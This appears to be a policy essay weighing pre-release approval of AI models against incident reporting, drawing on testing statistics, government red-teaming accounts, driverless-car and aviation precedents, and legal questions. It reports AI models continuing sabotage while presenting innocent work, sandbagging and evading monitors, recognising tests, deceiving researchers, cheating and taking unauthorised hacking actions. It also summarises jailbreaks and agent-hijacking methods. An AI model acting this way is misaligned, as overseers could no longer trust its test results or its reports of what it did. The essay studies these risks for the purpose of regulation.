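An agency that oversees AI needs to learn three things. Before a release, it needs to know whether the model is dangerous. After the release, it needs to know how often the model does harm, which depends on millions of users as well as on the model. It also needs to know whether models from different developers share a weakness, which no company can see from its own records alone.

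Testing before release is better for judging a single model, and reports from real use are better for measuring how often harm occurs. Either can reveal a weakness that models from different companies share, but only if the agency runs the same tests on every company's models or receives reports it can compare.

### Why tests miss rare harms

Suppose a model causes a certain harm once in every million uses. A tester who tries 10,000 typical uses has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If the public then uses the model 100 million times, the harm will occur about 100 times.

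A clean test result also doesn't rule out rare harms. If a harm never appears in 10,000 trials, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that it occurs less than about three times in 10,000 uses. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 30,000 cases. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in a million uses, the tester would need about 3 million trials. That may be feasible for short answers that a computer can grade, but not for tasks that take an AI agent hours.

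These figures assume that the tests resemble ordinary use. Misuse testers instead search for the worst case, as an attacker would, and a single success proves that the danger exists. So 10,000 attempts may be plenty to find a way past a model's safeguards but far too few to find an accident that occasionally affects ordinary users. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks depend so much on context that they may become apparent only after deployment. Bommasani and colleagues add that incident reports can reveal kinds of harm that regulators never thought to specify.

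Someone still has to notice the harm and report it. If people reported AI harms as rarely as doctors report drug side effects, the agency would learn of six in every 100 cases. An agency that didn't know the reporting rate couldn't tell whether six reports meant six cases or 600.

Reporting can work much better than this. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator, partly because at least ten other systems supplement the main reporting system. The developer of a hosted AI model also has records of how the model is used, so it could search them for incidents that nobody reported.

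### What passing a test is worth

The break-even calculation assumed that 2 percent of models are dangerous and that a review catches half of those and wrongly refuses 1 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 would be dangerous and 980 safe. About ten of each would fail, and about 980 models would pass, including ten dangerous ones. A model that passes therefore has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, down from 2 percent before the review, while one that fails has about a 50 percent chance.

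| Share of dangerous models that the test catches | Risk after a pass | Risk after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | 17% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 51% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 65% |

With these numbers, an agency learns much more from a failure than from a pass. But about half the models that fail are safe, so a failure is a better reason for a closer look than for a permanent ban. Since a pass leaves half the original risk, the agency should keep monitoring the model after approving it.

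A second test that also caught half of dangerous models would cut the remaining risk to about 0.5 percent, but only if it made different mistakes from the first. It would add almost nothing if both tests checked for the same things. Government testers are therefore most useful when they know things that the developer's staff don't, for example about weapons or espionage.

### What government testers found

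OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts in September 2025 of tests by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually deep access. AISI could use versions of the models without some of their guardrails, try unreleased safeguards and read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitored for misuse. OpenAI also turned off the automatic bans that would normally stop an attacker after a few suspicious requests.

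AISI began this work in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, meeting OpenAI's staff roughly weekly. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some classifiers. By the end, AISI could find a universal jailbreak only with sophisticated techniques, and its attempts set off many warnings.

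Testing a hosted product after release can still be very useful. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, but attacked the version already on the market. It found two security flaws, which it first thought were useless to attackers. When it combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

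Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar case. Government testers got past an early safeguard by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed a request. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned the safeguard instead of patching it. They found some weaknesses before deployment and others after it. Anthropic concluded that testers found more complex problems by working with a company over a long period than by doing a single evaluation.

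Both accounts come from companies that had good reason to describe the partnership as a success, and neither can show what the testers missed. Most of the findings concern ways around the safeguards, so they help a developer improve a model more than they help an agency decide whether to allow it. But the accounts are good evidence that testers learn more with deeper access and more time. AISI worked with OpenAI for about three months, whereas Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days. An agency with 30 days and only an ordinary customer's access would probably learn much less.

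AISI reported in 2026 that AI agents' measured abilities change when testers let them use more computation. An agency that can't afford as much computation as a serious attacker may therefore underestimate what a model can do.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers can show that a model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to do it. It is harder to find out how the model will behave when nobody is testing it. In April 2026, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported tests of four Claude models, including pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The testers put each model in simulated research jobs at an AI company, using 297 scenarios. None of the models started to sabotage the research.

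The testers then gave each model a record of work in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, the older Opus 4.6 did so 3 percent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. In 65 percent of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its private reasoning was about sabotage but the work it presented looked innocent. The figure for the two older models was 5 to 8 percent.

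All four models could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from records of real use when the testers asked them to. AISI therefore couldn't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. A model that behaved well only in tests would pass just as a safe model would, however many tests the agency ran. If many dangerous models behaved this way, the review would catch far fewer than half of them, and a pass would be weaker evidence that a model is safe.

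OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable. Many of the tests use deliberately difficult cases, so their scores don't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. OpenAI had mostly told the model to evade its monitors in the experiments behind this finding, so they are evidence that Astra can do this, not that it tends to.

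The developer and the government also reached different findings about Astra. OpenAI found it better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within the limits of its tasks. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software it relies on. Both findings can be correct, because a model can improve in most situations and get worse in one. But a regulator that relied only on OpenAI's results would have missed the increase in these attacks.

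A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026, AISI was testing agents' hacking skills with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised real-world actions across 10 of 122 test runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers weren't sure when the agents understood that their actions were real. So a model that believes it is being tested could look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in normal use.

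The same month, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of cyber abilities. An agency can discover this kind of shared weakness by testing many models, whereas a company that saw cheating only in its own model might blame a quirk of that model's training.

### A model that failed

Tests can still catch serious problems. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026).

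The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a product because of its own tests, but it can't show how many dangerous models those tests would miss.

Under either system, regulators may not learn about models that developers abandon before release. California's release reports don't cover these models, though the state's confidential summaries of internal risk might mention them. An agency with the power to approve releases might not hear about them either, if developers drop them before applying. Failed models are especially informative because they can show which training methods go wrong, and an agency could use them to check whether its own tests detect a model that is known to misbehave. Requiring developers to notify the regulator when they abandon a model for safety reasons would provide this information without delaying any release.

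### Reports that nobody can count or compare

A rise in reported incidents may mean that AI has become more harmful, that more people are using it, or that more people are reporting problems. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations for one type of harm. They looked at conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimated how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

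| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds, although the chance that any one conversation would be harmful fell by almost half. If an agency had only the total, it would conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous and might order developers to abandon safeguards that were working. It might overlook 1.6 million extra harmful conversations if it had only the rate.

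These estimates are rough. They apply figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and Mengesha and colleagues put only a 59 percent probability on their conclusion that use grew while the rate of harm fell. The estimates were possible only because OpenAI chose to publish how many of its users showed signs of suicidal planning and how well its models responded. A public database of AI incidents had just two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

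A regulator could fix much of this by requiring developers to report how much people use their models as well as what goes wrong. That wouldn't work for every harm. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't tell whether AI-assisted cyberattacks were causing more harm per attempt, because attackers don't declare their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

Vague categories make the counts even harder to interpret. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The OECD's monitor collects news reports of both AI incidents and hazards, and its entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) records the launch of a model that had not yet harmed anyone. Logging the launch as a hazard may be reasonable, but a total that counts it alongside deaths and thefts has no clear meaning.

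A narrow definition creates the opposite problem. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. A hospital that recorded only major harm would lose more than 99 percent of its evidence about what goes wrong. The July break-ins that fell outside California's law were also warnings that a narrow definition missed.

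Regulators may be unable to compare even reports of similar events. In the United States, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 requirements, some of them overlapping, for reporting cyber incidents. Wei and Heim warn that such fragmentation makes it hard to combine the data. AI reporting is starting to fragment in the same way. Mengesha and colleagues point out that serious-incident reports under the EU's AI Act go to different authorities, which have no duty to consolidate them.

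If two developers each told California that an agent had escaped its test environment, officials might not be able to tell whether both agents had exploited the same flaw, because the state requires only a short description of what happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a draft standard form with fields for the model's version, how people were using it, how independently it could act, its tools and the safeguards in place. With that information, an agency could at least group similar cases.

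Reports of incidents involving agents need more detail, because the cause may lie many steps before the harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools for investigators. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, adds that reports should describe the agent's memory, the tasks it delegated and its interactions with other agents. The experts also warned that such reports could leak sensitive information or give attackers a new target. An agency could reduce these risks by collecting a short form in every case and requesting logs only when it investigates.

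### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars show how permits and reports can work together. Since 2021, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. Federal law doesn't require companies to get the driving software approved first, but California requires permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles both to test cars without a driver and to deploy them.

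In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and that they never mentioned the dragging aloud.

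The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA had also left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Regulators knew about the crash but lacked the detail that mattered most for safety, which was that the software had responded to a collision by moving the car with a person underneath it. A short and plain description of an AI incident could easily omit something equally important, so an agency needs the power to obtain the underlying records.

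NHTSA's crash reports don't include how far each company's cars have driven, so a company with ten times as many cars as its rival will probably report more crashes even if its cars are safer. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, publishes its mileage and reports that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. This is Waymo's own analysis, but outsiders can compare its crash counts with the reports it has to file with NHTSA.

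Even over 200 million miles of driving, chance could easily hide a real difference in death rates. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so ordinary drivers would cause only two or three deaths in 200 million. AI developers also have no measure as convenient as a mile, because a one-line question and a week of work by an agent could each count as one use. Regulators would probably need several measures, such as conversations for chatbots and hours of operation for agents.

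A good average can also hide a specific fault. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The DMV said that Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Waymo replied that the incidents on Highway 101 had caused no collisions or injuries.

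If Waymo is right about that, regulators would have learned nothing about the closure from a rule that covered only crashes. The DMV could act on a near miss because Waymo needed its permission to operate, and the agency could keep its response narrow. It added the freeway restriction to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026) but let the cars continue on city streets. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including three outside California (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

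An AI agency with a similar permit system could respond to an escaped agent by barring the model from working unsupervised on the internet, while still letting people use it as a chatbot. The agency would have to hear about escapes that hurt nobody to know that it should do this.

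## How each system discourages useful activity and candour

A duty to report incidents after the fact can discourage candour. When an AI agent escapes without hurting anyone, its developer can either keep quiet or report the escape and risk a fine, a lawsuit or a lost permit. If silence looks safer, some developers will stop reporting near misses, and some will stop looking for them. Prior approval mainly discourages building and releasing models, because the developer has to pay for a review and can't sell the model until the agency approves it.

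### Late and missing releases in Europe

The best evidence on delayed AI releases comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in June 2026. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. For the UK, the figure was 7 percent. GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each of the 68 delays and non-releases. It tentatively attributed 56 to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The other three remain unexplained.

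GovAI's summary gives the length of only one delay, the 71 days Europeans waited for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model in the world. European programmers could build it into their own products from the start. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model. Meta delayed or withheld the most, at about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. The problem has become rarer, and GovAI found no public release that reached either market late in the first five months of 2026.

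*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports a GovAI study that found data-protection law was the main cause of late launches, especially doubts about training on personal data. Technology companies often blame the AI Act, according to Markeviciute, but the study found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any model. However, the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

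That law generally lets a company launch a chatbot without asking anyone, and regulators respond afterwards. In 2023 Italy's regulator cut off ChatGPT for about a month, and Google postponed its Bard chatbot in the EU after the Irish regulator asked for more information. Companies were delaying releases because they couldn't tell what regulators would object to later. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays than the UK, which has broadly similar law, because EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain them. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), discussing the withdrawal of Fable 5, argues that a promise not to license models is worth little if officials can suddenly restrict any model they haven't approved.

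GovAI uses American release dates as its baseline, so it can't detect a rule that delays a model everywhere. It also can't count models that were never built, the kind of loss Peltzman tried to measure for medicines. Economists who studied Google's app store estimated that European data-protection law drove out about a third of existing apps and halved the launches of new ones. Some of those apps presumably relied on data they had no right to collect, so users didn't always lose something valuable.

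A review need not delay a release if it can be completed while the developer is preparing to launch. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said that shortening the proposed American review from 90 days to 30 would let companies comply without delaying new models, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. His claim looks optimistic, since OpenAI had shown GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and still had to postpone its full release.

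Delay also affects what outsiders can learn. In a newsletter reprinted by the advocacy group Encode, Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warned that barriers to release would lengthen the time when only a model's developer can use or study it.

### Costs for small and open-weight developers

Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that an average high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, would cost about €170,000. Meeting the AI Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. But researchers working for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality-management system would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A start-up may have only one product to cover that cost, which a large company can spread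 over dozens.

Laws on frontier models use thresholds to exempt most small companies. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for this and for requiring disclosure instead of approval, which leaves developers more room to experiment. But the foundation worries that the quarterly risk summaries large developers must file, even when nothing has changed, could become a formality that makes useful information harder to find.

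The R Street Institute quotes an open-source developer who warned that people working from "dorm rooms and dining tables" could not comply with licensing before release. That is a good objection to licensing every model but a weak one to a rule that starts at 10²⁶ operations, because these developers don't have the 29,000 specialised chips needed for a training run that large. Small developers could still be harmed indirectly if a large company decided not to publish a model they would have built on.

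Prior approval is particularly demanding for open-weights models. Their developers may have to show that a model would be safe even after other people had removed its safeguards and retrained it, whereas the developer of a hosted model has to show that its safeguards work. After-the-fact reporting is also harder for open developers, because they see little of how people use their models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the EU's code of practice allows for this difficulty and encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on their models. Most of the burden on open developers therefore comes before release, even though they don't need permission.

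The American review framework currently exempts open models made by US companies (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). A small company with a closed model has more reason to complain. Stan reports that the White House previewed the unpublished framework with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argue that this secrecy strengthens the biggest developers.

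They are probably right about companies approaching the frontier. Ramkumar's sources say that developers and the White House could disagree about which models count as state of the art. A company that officials have briefed can plan its tests and launch date accordingly, while a newcomer may have to guess. *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (ICLE, 2026) quotes ICLE scholar Kristian Stout, who fears a bottleneck that only the best-funded companies can get through. For now, the framework seems likely to affect mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so this concern is still a prediction about future competitors.

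### What companies avoid writing down

A duty to report problems gives a company a reason to avoid learning about them, because it can't report what it doesn't know. American carmakers must tell regulators about a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. In 2008 General Motors showed employees a presentation that listed words to avoid in writing, including "safety" and "defect", and suggested replacing "defect" with "does not perform to design".

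Some of GM's cars then had a faulty ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. GM didn't recall them until 2014, about a decade after its engineers first noticed the problem, and it compensated the families of 124 people who had died. An investigation that GM commissioned found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. The reporting duty wasn't the only cause, since GM also feared lawsuits and its departments shared information badly. But an AI developer would have similar reasons to describe a model's escape as "unexpected network activity".

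Figueroa and colleagues predicted this kind of wilful ignorance in their model of enforcement after release. SB 53 leaves room for it because a developer's 15 days to report an incident begin only when the developer discovers the incident.

Prior approval partly solves this problem, because a company can't get approval without submitting test results. But it may run only the tests it expects to pass, or leave out the ones that went badly. Drug companies used to do this with clinical trials, and since 2007 American law has required them to register most trials publicly and report the results. An AI agency could likewise ask developers to register their main safety tests before running them.

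### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake at the same place, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which can't punish them, began collecting the reports instead.

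Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA an account of what went wrong. Its analysts can call them for more detail, then remove identifying details, add the account to a public database and warn the industry about urgent hazards. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record the violation.

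NASA has received more than two million reports, but that total doesn't show how many people would have reported without protection. Denmark offers a better comparison. In 2001 it passed a law that made aviation reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and they filed more than 900 in the first year of the new system. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection may not explain the whole increase. But Denmark showed that a government can require people to report mistakes without punishing them for what they report.

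AI laws offer only part of this protection. California's SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records but doesn't stop the attorney general from using a report against the developer that filed it. In the EU, the AI Office receives confidential reports on behalf of the Commission, which can also impose fines. Techyes reports that developers who share models under the American executive order could get some confidentiality protections, but confidentiality alone doesn't prevent the government from acting on what it learns.

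SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation if they warn the authorities about serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Neither provision helps a company that wants to admit its own mistake.

Removing names would achieve little in AI, because so few companies build frontier models that readers could often guess which one had filed a report. Developers would need limits on how the government could use their reports. Complete immunity would go too far, since a company can profit from releasing an unsafe model, whereas a pilot gains little from flying badly. The government could reasonably waive penalties for accidental breaches that hurt nobody and that the developer reports promptly, while keeping liability for harm and fines for concealment. Officials could still use the report to order a repair or restrict the model.

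### Permission as political leverage

A government that can withhold permission can ask for things that have nothing to do with safety. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, points out that a developer would need officials' approval before it could earn revenue from a model. Officials might begin by asking for proof that the model won't help with cyberattacks, and a later administration might ask why the model's answers conflict with its policies. Loesel says this has already happened in China, where officials withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its politics.

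The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or delaying one company's model while a rival with investment from the president's family goes ahead. Stout adds that officials could pressure developers over lawful content or draw them into surveillance that no statute authorizes.

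There is no public evidence that officials have demanded political changes to a model in these reviews. The conditions Anthropic accepted when Fable 5 returned all concern security, according to the list in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. But Lawfare notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. It also notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order when his department was already fighting Anthropic in court. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were simply extreme about national security. If developers can't tell either, they have a reason to seek political favour.

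The government's use of a withdrawal power against Fable 5 shows that officials can gain leverage over a company without an approval requirement. Prior approval gives them more leverage, because they can punish a company simply by not answering its request. To withdraw a model, they have to issue an order, which the company can publicise and may be able to challenge.

Supporters of review reply that published criteria, deadlines and appeals would limit this power. Published criteria would help a company show that officials had treated two similar models differently, and an appeal would take the decision to someone outside the agency. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* finds that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a private company's model, and calls for one that would also bind the next administration.

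Appeals are probably the weakest of these protections. A lawsuit can easily outlast a model's commercial life, and a developer that will need approval again in a few months may not want to sue the agency. A deadline after which the developer can proceed protects it without an appeal, as long as officials can't keep restarting the review period, as the FDA did with thalidomide.

### When review becomes prior restraint

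The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it especially hard for the government to block speech in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't justified stopping them. Requiring a licence to speak can also be a prior restraint, even if officials grant most applications. Whether the First Amendment limits prior approval requirements for AI depends partly on whether a model or its answers count as speech.

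In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that publishing weights usually isn't speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, challenged a rule that required the State Department's permission to publish an encryption program. An appeals court sided with him because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, but other courts have followed the opinion's reasoning. Rozenshtein considers weights different because they are billions of numbers that even experts can't read, and they mainly serve as instructions for a computer.

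Rozenshtein allows that restricting weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, much as banning a video game would, although most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. The digital-rights group EFF, which represented Bernstein, takes a much broader view, maintaining that code is speech and that export controls on language models threaten free expression.

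Scholars also disagree about whether what models write is protected speech. Salib (2024) argues that it isn't, because a model has no right to free speech and its answers don't express its creators' thoughts, but that the First Amendment would still give AI some weaker protection as a tool that helps people speak.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* agrees that weights are probably unprotected, but thinks courts would probably protect both the code used to train and run models and, as the user's speech, a model's outputs. It concludes that approval rules could still survive. Tests of a model's conduct, such as whether it schemes or seeks power, might count as content-neutral, and the government would then need only an important reason for them. A test of whether the model explains how to make a biological weapon looks at content, so the government would need a compelling reason and a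 narrowly targeted rule. The paper thinks preventing such weapons could meet that standard. The paper's publisher calls it a starting point for future work. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether software or AI outputs are speech.

If a court did decide that an AI review was licensing speech based on its content, the agency would need clear standards and prompt decisions. Developers would need access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Ordinary prior approval conflicts with that last requirement because it makes the developer prove that the model is safe. A waiting period would be easier to defend because the agency already has to find grounds to object.

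Reporting laws can also raise free speech problems, because they compel companies to speak. A16z's *AI and the First Amendment*, from the policy arm of a venture-capital firm that invests in AI, discusses which requirements courts allow. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. A state could probably defend a duty to report plain facts, such as an agent reaching the internet, more easily than a duty to publish opinions about catastrophic risk.

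### Whether review makes people trust AI

Review can also encourage people to use a product. A hospital that can't test an AI model itself may adopt it sooner if a competent agency has tested it. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. The economists Matthew Grennan and Robert Town compared how doctors in Europe and the United States used coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open. Europe required less testing before sale, so its doctors got new stents sooner but knew less about them. In the economists' model, doctors are wary of products whose quality is uncertain, so testing can increase use as well as delay it. Grennan and Town estimated that the United States required about the right amount of testing and that Europe would have gained from requiring more.

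The evidence that government review increases use is much weaker for AI. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 70 percent said AI needed regulation, but that doesn't show they would use it more if governments reviewed it. Hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots that no agency had approved. Review is more likely to matter to hospitals, banks and other organisations that have a lot to lose from a bad choice.

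Those organisations would also need to know what the review covered. In the earlier example of a test that caught half the dangerous models, passing only reduced the chance that a model was dangerous from 2 percent to 1 percent. A bank that treated a pass as proof of safety and dropped its own checks could end up worse off. Because the American framework is unpublished, a bank can't find out what a model had to do to pass.

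## How developers can avoid each system

A developer can avoid a rule by staying outside its definitions, moving the regulated act somewhere the rule doesn't reach, or breaking the rule in secret. The first two methods work against both prior approval and after-the-fact notification, while secrecy works much better against notification than against prior approval.

A company can't release a model to the public in secret, so if the law required approval, anyone could compare the models on sale with a list of approved ones. Outsiders already check releases against weaker rules. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, an allegation OpenAI disputes. By contrast, a company may be the only one that knows about an incident it hasn't reported.

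Prior approval loses this advantage when it covers internal deployment. A company that used an unapproved model to work on its own code would look the same from outside as a company that had no such model. The agency would have to rely on employees, auditors and other sources, as it does for unreported incidents.

### Staying outside the definition

Some buyers of drug companies kept their deals just below the merger threshold, and an AI developer could similarly stop training just short of 10²⁶ operations. The think tank Brookings notes the worry that California's law encourages companies to do this, or to arrange their business so that revenue stays under $500 million. The leading developers would have to give up most of their sales to stay under the revenue threshold, so they are more likely to limit compute.

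Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer did this. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* reports that in January 2026, public information identified only OpenAI and xAI as having passed 10²⁶ operations, and only OpenAI as a "large" developer. In August, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to the news site Mission Local.

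A developer can also end up below a threshold without trying. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. At the fastest, it would take about 3 × 10²², less than the European Commission's guide figure for calling a model general-purpose.

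As developers spend more on training, more ordinary models also cross any fixed compute threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt those models but miss more of the capable ones that need little compute.

Another way developers may be able to stay below a training-compute threshold is to use more computation after training. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can make many attempts or reason for longer. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the smaller model could have comparable abilities and still fall below the threshold.

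*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a developer's gains from extra computation level off until researchers find better ways to use it, so a model like GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. The paper suggests adding a second threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. Most leading models now get such training, so the lower threshold would in practice become the main one. A company could reach it in 100 days with about 290 of the chips assumed earlier. A threshold that low is reasonable for a short notice, but it would bring far too many models into a system of prior approval.

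A capability test would deal with these gaps more directly, since a model that can hack into a bank is dangerous however little compute its training used. But nobody can run the test before training, and a developer that wants its model to stay below the threshold has a reason to test it less thoroughly. The agency would need to run the test itself or check how the developer ran it.

A test based on company size is easier to check, and it can cover every model a company builds, including those it never releases. One objection from Bommasani and colleagues was that it would miss a small firm with a very capable model. Distillation makes such firms more likely.

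How easily developers can avoid a law also depends on how it combines its thresholds. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that exceed both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold, so a company can avoid these duties by staying below either one. If exceeding one were enough, a developer would have to stay below both. Spending on AI development would then be a better test than revenue, because a revenue test would cover high-revenue companies that trained only a small model, such as supermarket chains. A law could use spending or compute to decide who must notify the agency, and capability tests to decide which models need closer review.

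### Moving the act elsewhere

A developer can avoid a rule on releases only by giving up customers in the places it covers, as companies did when they withheld models from the EU. A rule on training applies where the computers are, so a developer could train abroad and still sell the model at home. To prevent this, a country that required approval for training would also have to bar the sale of models trained without it, including those trained abroad.

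Moving between American states is less effective. Most major AI companies operate in California, and Brookings thinks they are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. The state laws are also so similar that a developer would gain little by leaving California.

Moving abroad is harder for a large training run than for a small one, because few places have 29,000 advanced chips available. It gets easier as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. *The Closing Window* predicts that dangerous training will become possible on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, it says, rules based on compute would probably become unworkable.

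### When it pays to keep quiet

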